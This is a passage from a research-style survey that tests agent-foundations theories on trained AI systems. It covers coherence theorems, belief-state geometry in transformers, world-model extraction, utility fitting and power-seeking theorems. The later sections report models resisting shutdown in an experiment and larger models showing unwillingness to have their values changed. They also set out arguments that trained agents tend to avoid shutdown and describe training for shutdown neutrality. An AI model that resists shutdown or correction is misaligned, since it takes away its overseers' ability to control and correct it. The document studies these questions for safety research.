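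Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses examples of this sort to introduce a large family of coherence theorems. Many people concluded from such theorems that a sufficiently capable AI system will behave as if it maximises expected utility. To support that conclusion, a theorem would have to show that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy when another is better for it in some respect and worse in none. In *there are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, argued that no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, covers only agents that satisfy its axioms, and does not prove that agents lose anything by breaking them.

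The axiom in dispute is completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose someone cannot rank a career in music against a career in law, and a $1,000 raise in the music job would not change that. They are not indifferent, because if they were, any raise in the music job would make them prefer it. In the standard money pump, they swap the music job for the law job, then swap the law job for the same music job with $1,000 less pay. They have no objection to either swap, yet they end up worse off.

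Thornley's answer is a rule that agents never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up the better-paid music job, the person may stay in law but will refuse the worse-paid music job. For agents who can foresee their choices, Thornley gives a broader rule that excludes any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something they prefer. These agents avoid the loss without ranking music against law.

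Wentworth had suggested a different rule, that agents with incomplete preferences should trade only for something they strictly prefer. This also defeats the pump above, but it fails if someone offers the law job first and would then exchange it for the music job with a raise. The person refuses the law job because they don't strictly prefer it, so they never get the raise.

Some critics replied that Thornley's title is plainly wrong, since the theorems exist and are about a kind of coherence. This dispute is mostly about wording, because the critics agree with Thornley that the theorems assume completeness. A better reply is that Thornley's rule gradually fills in the missing preferences. After moving from music to law, the person treats law as better than the worse-paid music job, and after enough such choices may look like someone with complete preferences. But which missing preferences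 are filled in depends on which offers the agent receives, and an agent that has made few choices still lacks most of them.

Yudkowsky's essay argues, without relying on any theorem, that if a much smarter machine wastes effort in ways too subtle for people to detect, they may as well treat it as coherent. This is a reasonable assumption about waste, but an agent that follows Thornley's rule wastes nothing, so the argument does not rule out incomplete preferences.

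The dispute affects which designs theorists consider. Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that would make an agent accept shutdown, and any agent with a utility function has complete preferences. Thornley has since proposed training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would have no preference about whether shutdown comes early or late. If coherence required completeness, this proposal would be a mistake. Thornley challenged the step from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to agents in general. Nobody found an error in the proof, and checking it again cannot settle whether that step is sound.

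### The precedent of computability

In the 1930s, mathematicians tried to define which functions a person could calculate by following fixed rules. Kurt Gödel, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, defined the general recursive functions by systems of equations. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function. Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The three look very different even for addition:

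- **Recursive equations:** x + 0 = x, and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1.
- **Lambda calculus:** the number n is the instruction "apply f to x, n times", so m + n means applying f n times and then m more times.
- **Turing machine:** the tape holds m strokes, a blank and n strokes. The machine fills the blank with a stroke and erases the last one.

By 1937 Stephen Kleene and Turing had proved that the three definitions pick out the same functions. This agreement would have been very unlikely if each definition had been an arbitrary choice. The definitions were not all independent, since Gödel, Church and Kleene were in contact at Princeton, but Turing worked out his in Cambridge without knowing of Church's.

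Turing needed an exact definition of a procedure to solve a problem in logic. He learned from Max Newman's lectures in 1935 that David Hilbert's decision problem, which asked for a procedure to decide whether any given statement of formal logic is valid, was still open. Turing used his definition to prove that no such procedure exists, and the title of his 1936 paper names the decision problem as its application. Some defenders of agent foundations describe him as studying computation so that people could build better computers, but the history does not support this. No general-purpose electronic computer existed in 1936, and "computer" still meant a person who did calculations. Turing's own designs for an electronic computer came about a decade later.

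The precedent shows that a definition made to answer a question in logic can become very useful. Turing also had an advantage over people who study agency, because Hilbert's question was precise in every respect but one, and anyone could see whether the new definition was good enough to answer it.

No comparable agreement appears to exist for agency. LessWrong's list of posts on agent foundations includes several attempts to define or measure agency and optimisation. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2022 that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. In 2020 Alex Flint had defined an optimising system as one that tends towards a small set of states from many starting points, even after disturbances. A room with a thermostat meets Flint's definition, because it returns to 20 degrees after someone opens a window.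 But if an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and so fails Kenton's test. The two definitions do not cover the same systems, though they do not contradict each other, because Flint was defining optimisation and not agency.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives different results depending on the choice of universal machine. Expected utility comes closer to the agreement found among definitions of computability, since Frank Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage reached it from different sets of axioms. However, they all assumed completeness, so part of their agreement may come from that shared assumption.

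Even full agreement between definitions would not show that they fit anything real. Gödel was not persuaded by Church's proposal and, as Church later recalled, called it "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Turing's analysis later persuaded him that mathematicians had found the right definition. Turing had compared his definition with what it was meant to describe, a person working with pencil and paper who can distinguish only so many symbols and take in only so much of the page at once.

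Theorists of agency have no such analysis of trained AI systems. They can prove what an agent with a given utility function would do about its shutdown button, and a computer can check the proof, but the proof does not establish whether a language model has anything like a utility function. Some researchers have begun to measure how consistent such models' preferences are, which they have to do by questioning the models.

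## Predictions about learning and world models tested on trained networks

Theories of ideal prediction are easier to test than theories of goals, because an experimenter who generates the training data can calculate the ideal answer and compare the network's answer with it. Most of the predictions that researchers have checked this way come from neighbouring subjects, such as the mathematics of causation and the physics of chaotic systems, and few come from agent foundations itself. Some researchers made their prediction before they looked inside the network. Others fitted a theory to behaviour they already knew about, which is weaker evidence because a flexible theory can usually fit known results.

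### Random programs as a test for language models

Wyeth predicted in the LessWrong thread that a language model trained on ordinary text would be reasonably good at predicting the output of random programs without further training. It would do this through in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt while the model's weights stay fixed. Solomonoff induction is the ideal method for this task, so success would suggest that in-context learning resembles it.

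Wyeth tried to refute the idea in a one-week project with GPT-2, a family of early language models from OpenAI. Random programs produced 10,000 sequences of zeros and ones, and Wyeth scored each model by the probability it gave to each digit before seeing it. For comparison, Wyeth also tested a set of statistical models that guess each digit from the few before it, and a network trained specially for the task. The GPT-2 models easily beat the statistical models and came close to the specially trained network, but Wyeth had trained that network for only about a tenth as long as its designers did.

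If GPT-2 had done no better than the statistical models, Wyeth would have considered the comparison with Solomonoff induction baseless. Its success is harder to interpret, because the prediction set no threshold for "reasonably well" and larger GPT-2 models did not consistently do better than smaller ones. One commenter suggested that any method that searches a rich enough space of patterns would tend to find simple ones first, and so would score well even if it worked quite differently from Solomonoff induction. Wyeth does not know which explanation is right. In the thread, Wyeth called the evidence "very loose" and traced the idea to agent foundations, "or at least 'learning foundations'".

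The method for training the special network comes from *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), by Jordi Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It makes each program's frequency in the training data proportional to its weight in Solomonoff induction. Suppose that only two programs print a sequence beginning 0101. One is 5 bits long and continues with 0, and the other is 8 bits long and continues with 1. Coin flips produce the first program with probability 1/32 and the second with probability 1/256, so the first appears eight times as often in the training data. A network that learns these frequencies perfectly will give 0 a probability of 8/9, as Solomonoff induction does.

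This reasoning applies to perfect training on unlimited data. Extending it to a real network requires assuming that the network comes close to the same result after training on programs that the experimenter stops after a fixed time. Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks also predicted sequences from simpler sources well, including some that follow a formal grammar. Failure on those sequences would have shown that the training or the sample of programs was inadequate.

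No real predictor can approximate Solomonoff induction on every sequence. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal's optimality properties. An argument in the style of Hilary Putnam shows the difficulty. For any computable predictor, there is a program that runs it and always prints the binary digit to which it gives the lower probability. The predictor gives each printed digit a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per digit, or at least a million bits over a million digits. Solomonoff induction would lose no more in total than the length of the program in bits.

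Such sequences rarely occur in text, so a defender can reply that they hardly matter. But anyone who claims that a language model approximates Solomonoff induction then needs to say which sequences the claim covers. Sterkenburg's chapter *Solomonoff induction* (2026) also questions whether the method is a useful ideal for machine learning at all.

Wyeth also cited a result in the opposite direction, from random computation to text. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) asked whether training on random computations would help a network with real data chosen later. In theory it should, because a mixture of all computable sources gives some weight to whichever source the real data come from. Bloem passed random characters through small neural networks with random weights, then passed some of the output through more random networks to give it more structure.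 With enough passes, the process can produce anything that a universal Turing machine computes in a given number of steps, though the guarantee weakens exponentially with each pass.

Bloem trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on about 20 million of these sequences. Guessing at random among 256 characters gives a loss of 8 bits per character, and the trained networks had a lower loss on every dataset. On real text and code, they also clearly beat a statistical model that predicts each character from up to five before it, and larger networks did better still. When Bloem further trained one of the networks on Wikipedia or the Linux kernel's code, it reached its best performance about a million examples sooner than a network trained from scratch. The network trained from scratch ended up at a similar level, so for a single task, training on the 20 million artificial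 examples requires more training than it saves.

Bloem's networks also failed at some simple tasks. One was to predict a sequence in which each group of six random bits is followed by the same six in reverse. Half the bits are fully predictable, so an ideal predictor needs only 0.5 bits per character. Bloem acknowledges that a truly universal predictor would have no trouble here, and that calling the method universal is a slight overstatement. The results support the prediction that random computation is useful training data, but they are evidence against the assumption that this training comes close to the ideal.

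*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), by Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei, mostly explains known facts about language models, treating several of their abilities as natural consequences of approximating Solomonoff induction. It also derives a new method for choosing the worked examples in a prompt, favouring those on which the model is less confident, and reports that the method helps. That was a real test, but someone with no theory of induction might also think of the method, as a teacher might when choosing examples that a student finds hard.

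### A fractal inside a transformer

Computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, led to a much more specific prediction. It concerns hidden Markov models, which are sources that move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. To predict as well as possible, an observer who sees only the symbols must track the probability that the source is in each state. This list of probabilities is called the belief state.

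Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Someone who starts watching in the middle does not know which of the three comes next:

| Digits seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
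| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same chance for the next digit but differ about what follows. If the next digit is a 1, an observer who had seen 0, 1 knows that a 0 comes next, while one who had seen 1, 0 knows only that the digit after it is random. An ideal predictor must therefore remember more than it needs for its next guess. In general, if η is the current belief state and the observer sees symbol x, the new belief state is

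$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where the matrix T^(x) holds the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

When a source has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. For a source called Mess3, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to guess the next symbol from Mess3 would contain this fractal in its residual stream, the list of numbers that carries information from layer to layer.

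The theory does not guarantee this. A 2001 theorem implies that a recurrent network, which updates one internal state as it reads, must keep all the information relevant to the future to predict perfectly. Transformers work differently, so for them the claim was a hypothesis. A network could also store the information in a form that a linear formula cannot recover. Someone has since hand-built a transformer that perfectly predicts another of the test sources without storing its belief states linearly. The experiment could therefore have failed informatively, by showing that training finds such solutions.

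The network had four layers, and its residual stream had 64 numbers at each position. Shai and colleagues fed it every possible sequence of up to ten symbols and used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the 64 numbers that best matched the true belief states. The regression had 195 adjustable numbers, far too few to fit a separate point for each of the 59,049 ten-symbol sequences. The weighted sums reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

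They also checked that the method had not created the pattern. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it remained when they fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states so that each sequence had the wrong one, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

A second source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. Distances between the network's internal points matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had stored information about bits beyond the next one, as the theory requires.

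However, Shai and colleagues found this geometry only by combining the numbers from all layers, not in the last layer or any other single one. They explain that a network can discard distinctions once it no longer needs them for the next bit. This explanation is reasonable, but the theory had not specified where the belief states would be, so several different results would have been consistent with it.

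In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on Mess3-type sources. They found the expected fractal at the output but a different one halfway through the layer. The ideal observer updates its beliefs one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer's attention mechanism gathers information from all earlier positions at once. They therefore worked out the best update possible under that restriction, which starts from the long-run average and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol. This formula produces the unexpected fractal, but they derived it after seeing the shape.

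The same formula also describes how much attention the network should give each earlier symbol. In these sources, the hidden state moves to each of the other two states with probability x at every step and otherwise stays where it is. An observer who knows the current state gives it probability 1, which is 2/3 above the average of 1/3. One step later, the probability of that state is 1 − 2x, which is ⅔(1 − 3x) above the average. The usefulness of information about the past is therefore multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, or 0.55 when x is 0.15. Attention in the trained network fell off at this rate. The network's designers had not built this rate into it, so the match supports the theory more strongly than the explanation of the fractal does.

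All these sources have three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. A language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens, and Shai and colleagues expect its belief states to need more dimensions than its residual stream has, so it would have to compress them in a way the theory does not yet describe. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for such shapes in large language models. Ordinary text has no labels for its hidden variables, and the paper concludes that confirming a belief state there would require evaluation methods that do not exist yet. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that the earlier experiments used wholly artificial languages. As a compromise, it proposes that experimenters generate natural-looking text that depends on a hidden variable they design, so that they again know the right answer.

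Simplex, Shai and Riechers's research group, studies these questions for AI safety, but their prediction is based on the physics of prediction, not on the theory of agents. The result shows that a theory of an ideal reasoner can correctly predict details of a trained network. All the networks in these experiments only predict, so the experiments don't test whether this extends to systems with goals.

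### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent that copes well with enough changes to its surroundings must have learned what causes what. The agent's regret δ is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy. If an agent has no regret under any of a large set of changes, its choices determine the complete causal model of everything that affects its utility. If δ is small, the choices determine the model approximately, with an error that grows in proportion to δ. The proof applies to decisions that do not affect the environment, such as classifying an image.

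A bet shows how choices can reveal a cause. An agent gains 1 if it bets that a machine will overheat and is right, loses 1 if it is wrong, and gets 0 if it declines. We tell it that with probability q someone will switch off the fan, and that otherwise someone will cool the machine so that it cannot overheat. Let p be the chance that switching off the fan causes overheating. The bet is worth

$$q\,[p-(1-p)]-(1-q)=2pq-1$$

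so an ideal agent starts betting when q reaches 1/(2p). If it starts at q = 0.625, p must be 0.8. An agent with regret of up to 0.05 might start slightly too early or too late, and our estimate of p could then be anywhere from about 0.76 to 0.84.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables each, and compared its errors with those of random guessing. They simulated the agents' policies instead of training networks, so a failure would have exposed a fault in the method or the calculation but would not have been evidence about how AI systems learn.

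Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned from new surroundings to new goals. Their agent lives in an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. It receives goals made up of as many as n steps in order, and for every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They proved that anyone who can observe its choices can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

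$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the bound is about 0.105 for goals of 51 steps and 0.0105 for goals of 5,001 steps. If P is 0.001, the bound for goals of 51 steps is nearly 0.007, or about seven times P, so a fairly capable agent may know almost nothing about rare events.

The proof also uses bets. Suppose an action succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The experimenter asks the agent to bet on whether the action will succeed at most k times in 100 attempts or more than k times, and the agent's first move shows which it has chosen. An ideal agent switches to "at most k" when k reaches 30, and the formula (k − ½)/100 gives an estimate of 0.295. The experimenter learns nothing this way about an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, and Richens and colleagues proved that no other method could do better.

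The theorem assumes only that the agent usually succeeds, which is easier to check than whether its preferences are coherent. Richens and colleagues point out that current AI systems violate the coherence axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage. They also present the result as a clearer version of the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often summarise as the claim that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Wentworth had already examined that theorem's weakness, which is that the "model" may be a rule for taking the same action in every state.

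Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience and estimated the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices. The average error was 0.171 for the least experienced agents with goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for the most experienced agents with the longest goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them, but the average error still fell at the rate expected from the bound.

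This result is limited evidence for the theorem's main claim, because the agents were built around a world model. Each learned the environment's probabilities from experience and used them to plan. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each combination of state and action about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes would leave a typical error of about 0.03. The method therefore recovered roughly what the agents had learned. But the experiment could not have found a capable agent without a world model, and a failure would have discredited only the extraction method.

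*World Models in Pieces* (2026) disputes the assumption that a single limit on the failure rate can hold for every goal. It constructs a goal on which an imperfect agent can exceed any such limit, and argues that guarantees based on this assumption are therefore impossible. It instead proves a separate guarantee for each transition, which depends on the agent's success at goals related to that transition. The criticism fits the experiment, in which no agent met the assumption. Richens and colleagues had already noted that their proof needs success on only a small set of goals, so the theorem still has content, though it applies less widely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

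*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) comes closer to testing the main claim, because its networks learned without an explicit world model. They controlled Reacher, a simulated robot arm, and learned Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. A Q-value combines the immediate reward with the value of the next state, so someone who knows the rewards for several goals can work backwards from the Q-values to identify the next state.

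In the main comparison, the experimenters trained networks of different sizes on only four goals. Networks that earned more reward contained more accurate world models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and world-model error. The experimenters also trained new policies entirely inside a world model extracted from a network that had learned only goals about position. These policies performed almost optimally on three goals that the original network had not been trained on. If successful networks had yielded poor world models, that would have suggested that the theorem's conditions are too strict to describe such agents.

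The theorem that Richens and colleagues had published a year earlier predicted this pattern. Network size could also explain the correlation, since a larger network may both control the arm better and store more information about it, without one depending on the other. The near-optimal policies are stronger evidence that the world models were accurate, but only for a simulated arm whose rewards the experimenters had defined.

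## Predictions about goals and preferences tested on trained systems

Researchers have to infer any goals a language model may have from its behaviour, because nobody has written down what it is supposed to want in every situation, whereas the experimenters did this for the robot arm. Based on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, researchers can check whether the model's choices are coherent, as an expected-utility maximiser's would be.

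### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The model had to answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the two options, because some models favour one letter. They then assumed that each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance vₓ, and that the chance of choosing x over y is

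$$\Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}$$

where Φ converts the distance d along the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x 84 per cent of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best match some of the choices, and the experimenters test them on the rest. The list contains 124,750 possible pairs and the formula has only 1,000 adjustable numbers, so it could easily have failed.

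The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time. The utility that larger models assigned to a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

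*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a similar trend in 20 models choosing among Quora questions. More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this came from weak models that tended to pick options by their position. Among the 14 models left without them, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation was only −0.43, which could be due to chance with so few models.

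### Whether the fit is more than a fit

A good fit is weak evidence of goals, because any rule that ranks a fixed list will produce one. A model that always chose the outcome that came first in the alphabet would have no cycles in its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also had a model answer as various American politicians, and obtained a separate set of utilities for each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. One model can therefore produce many consistent rankings, and a good fit doesn't show which of them, if any, reflects the model's own preferences.

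A real utility function should also predict what the model does when someone rewords the question, changes one of the options, or makes the outcome depend on the model's work, and researchers have tried all three.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how wording and format affected five models' answers to questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They also re-examined the claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others when it had to favour one, but it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries when they added that answer.

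In their own checks, Mazeika and colleagues had translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and labels, and put the questions after long passages of software code. The utilities hardly changed, but every version still forced the model to choose. Mazeika and colleagues noted that a model may deny favouring one country when asked outright. They regard its forced choices as more revealing, whereas Khan and colleagues think the question itself produces the preference.

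"No preference" is also ambiguous. It could mean that GPT-4o values the lives equally, or that it has no ranking of them, which would violate completeness. The $1,000 raise used to distinguish indifference from a missing preference between careers in music and law has an equivalent here, which is to add one more life to one side. An agent that values all lives equally will save eleven people in one country over ten in another.

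Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the options in a similar way. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 original outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with the same 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model chooses A over B, it should also choose an improved A over B, so its chance of choosing A should never fall as A improves. Across 16 configurations of models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, this held for only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step sequences. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time, so they usually recognised the improvement.

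One reversal anywhere in a sequence counts as a failure. If reversals were independent, about one in every twelve steps would be enough to lower the pass rate to 59.5 per cent. The test is also too easy in one respect, because a model that ignored the improvements and always chose the unrelated outcome would pass every time. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80 per cent, but its choices changed unusually little as the outcomes improved, so its score may reflect insensitivity as well as consistency.

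Giving the models time to reason raised the pass rate of all three sizes of GPT-5.4, but larger models did not consistently pass more often. From smallest to largest, they passed 25, 54 and 41 per cent of the time without reasoning, and 58, 74 and 59 per cent with it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply emerge with scale. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles among mostly unrelated outcomes, so both groups' measurements can be right.

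Stating how much inconsistency is acceptable makes a result easier to interpret. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) sets such a limit in a test involving seven moral principles. A model passes if a single ranking of the principles agrees with its choice between each pair at least half the time, or at least nine times in ten in a stricter version. Even the weaker version is hard to pass by chance. A model whose majority choices were random would pass about once in 416 tries, because only 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million possible patterns of majority choices across the 21 pairs match a ranking.

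In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) examined whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. They fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries and were not told which kind of outcome was at stake.

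The judges preferred the entry written for the better prize 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no different from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman kept the prize the same and urged the model to do well on one entry, the judges preferred that entry 76.8 per cent of the time. The models wrote worse when the prize was harmful, so they did not ignore the prizes altogether.

An ideal agent that lost nothing by working harder would do its best for any prize worth having. These models were not doing their best, since urging improved their work. If they do lose something by working harder, a more valuable prize should have drawn more effort, but it did not. Either way, they did not behave like maximisers of the fitted utilities. One could still object that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, or that their goals show only in longer tasks that require planning.

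These experiments bear on whether language models satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, not on the theorem itself. Capable models come close to satisfying the axioms when they choose from a fixed list, but the fitted utilities have not predicted their behaviour well outside that setting. Mazeika and colleagues also found that they could estimate the utilities with a simple formula from the numbers inside larger models. This shows that the models contain the information, but not that they use it to decide what to do.

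### Power-seeking after training

The power-seeking theorem of Turner and colleagues assumes that an agent follows an optimal policy, but even a system with a consistent goal may not do so. Turner later conceded that an early critic had been right to call the focus on optimal policies misguided, and that disagreeing had been a serious error. Turner still thinks the theorems are interesting when applied to goals that a system represents internally and uses to plan, but not when applied to policies that are optimal for a reward function. The distinction matters because developers use reward to change a network's behaviour, and the trained network need not be trying to obtain reward.

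*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* removed the assumption of optimality. It requires only that a decision-making process be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings, such as its goal, can redirect its choices. If more changes redirect its choices towards one set of options than away from it, most settings lead to that set. Turner considers this version better suited to realistic agents, but applying it to a trained system still requires knowing which settings training will produce.

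Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to supply this step in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training gives an agent a goal, which they represent as a reward for each state. Many goals fit the training data equally well. In the video game CoinRun, for example, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

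Krakovna and Kramar then imagine the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on into states that it never met in training:

1. The agent's goal assigns rewards to these new states, but they had no effect on its behaviour in training. Rearranging them therefore gives another goal that fits the training data.
2. Suppose that under some goal the agent prefers to shut down. Shutdown pays its reward once, while a state that the agent can revisit pays repeatedly.
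3. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the states it can revisit. If the agent cares enough about the future, it now prefers to carry on.
4. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n different counterparts that favour carrying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

With nine states to revisit, the figure is 90 per cent. How much the agent must care about the future depends on how often it can return. Suppose it can reach a state on its fifth time step and every five time steps after that. If it values each time step at 0.9 times the one before, the visits together are worth 1.6 times a single immediate visit, so step 3 works. At 0.8, they are worth only 0.6 times a single immediate visit, and step 3 fails.

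The formula is the same as for the fork with n exits on the right, but Krakovna and Kramar count only goals that fit the training. They still assume that training picks one of these goals at random, and they list this among the assumptions that need investigation. This assumption is questionable because networks usually treat similar states alike, whereas a random rearrangement ignores similarity. The proof also requires shutdown to be new to the agent, so it doesn't apply if developers include shutdown in the training.

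*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to the original theorem's use of rearranged goals. Knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it will do with the values it has. Most rearrangements of a nurse's values might make the nurse dangerous to patients, but that gives a hospital no reason to fear the nurse. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection, because in their setting nobody knows which of the rearranged goals the agent has. The objection still applies if training favours some of those goals over others.

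*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that the general claim has some truth but doubts that it predicts much, because in many situations none of an agent's options gives clearly more power than the others. The paper expects better predictions where an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, but nobody can safely test those situations.

Krakovna and Kramar did not run an experiment. A direct experiment would train many agents on the same task, place each in a new environment with a known number of states it can revisit, and count how many avoid shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites POWERplay, a set of tools for measuring incentives to seek power in small simulated environments, but describes whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable as an open question.

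*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines in detail a different, often-cited experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They asked 13 language models to work through a list of mathematics problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they told the models that the next use of the command would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 managed to go on answering problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

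An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2 per cent for o3, zero for GPT-5 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2 per cent when it was told that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three models stopped resisting once the instructions explained that the way to shut down was to ask for the next problem.

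Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that this is weak evidence about catastrophes because the task involved no serious harm and one model accounted for most of the persistent resistance. The result is also poor evidence for or against the power-seeking theorems. The models were told to finish a task, and conflicting instructions are enough to explain their behaviour. The experiment did not vary their goals or count the states available to them, so it did not test the theorems or the assumptions needed to apply them to trained agents.

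Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they fitted to models favoured power. Larger models tended to rank outcomes that gave an AI coercive power lower, while models of all sizes moderately favoured other kinds of power. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed. But the theorems treat power as a means to other goals, so a model could rank coercive power low when asked about it and still seek power when it helped with a task.

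### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

Thornley's proposal starts from the same theory but uses it to design an agent. Several theorems show that agents with complete preferences will often have reasons to cause or prevent their own shutdown. Thornley's agents would instead have preferences only between lives of the same length, a condition called POST. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proves that POST, together with other conditions, makes an agent neutral, which roughly means that it never gives anything up to change when shutdown is likely to come.

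Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, turned this into a training method. They define preference purely by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Their agent moves around a small grid, collecting coins of different values before a fixed time runs out, and can press a button to get more time. It plays the same grid many times. In run i, a coin of value c earns a reward of

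$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

where N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Repeating a length therefore lowers the reward.

Consider an agent that always collects as much as it can over two runs, with two possible lengths and λ = 0.81. Its reward for the first run is 1. Its reward for the second is √0.81 = 0.9 if it repeats the length and 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 if it switches. Always picking the same length therefore gives a total of 1.9. The agent can't plan to switch, because the two runs look identical to it, but if it picks each length with equal probability, it switches half the time and its expected total is about 2.01. Thornley and colleagues proved that in any series of two or more runs, every policy with the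 highest expected reward chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each length.

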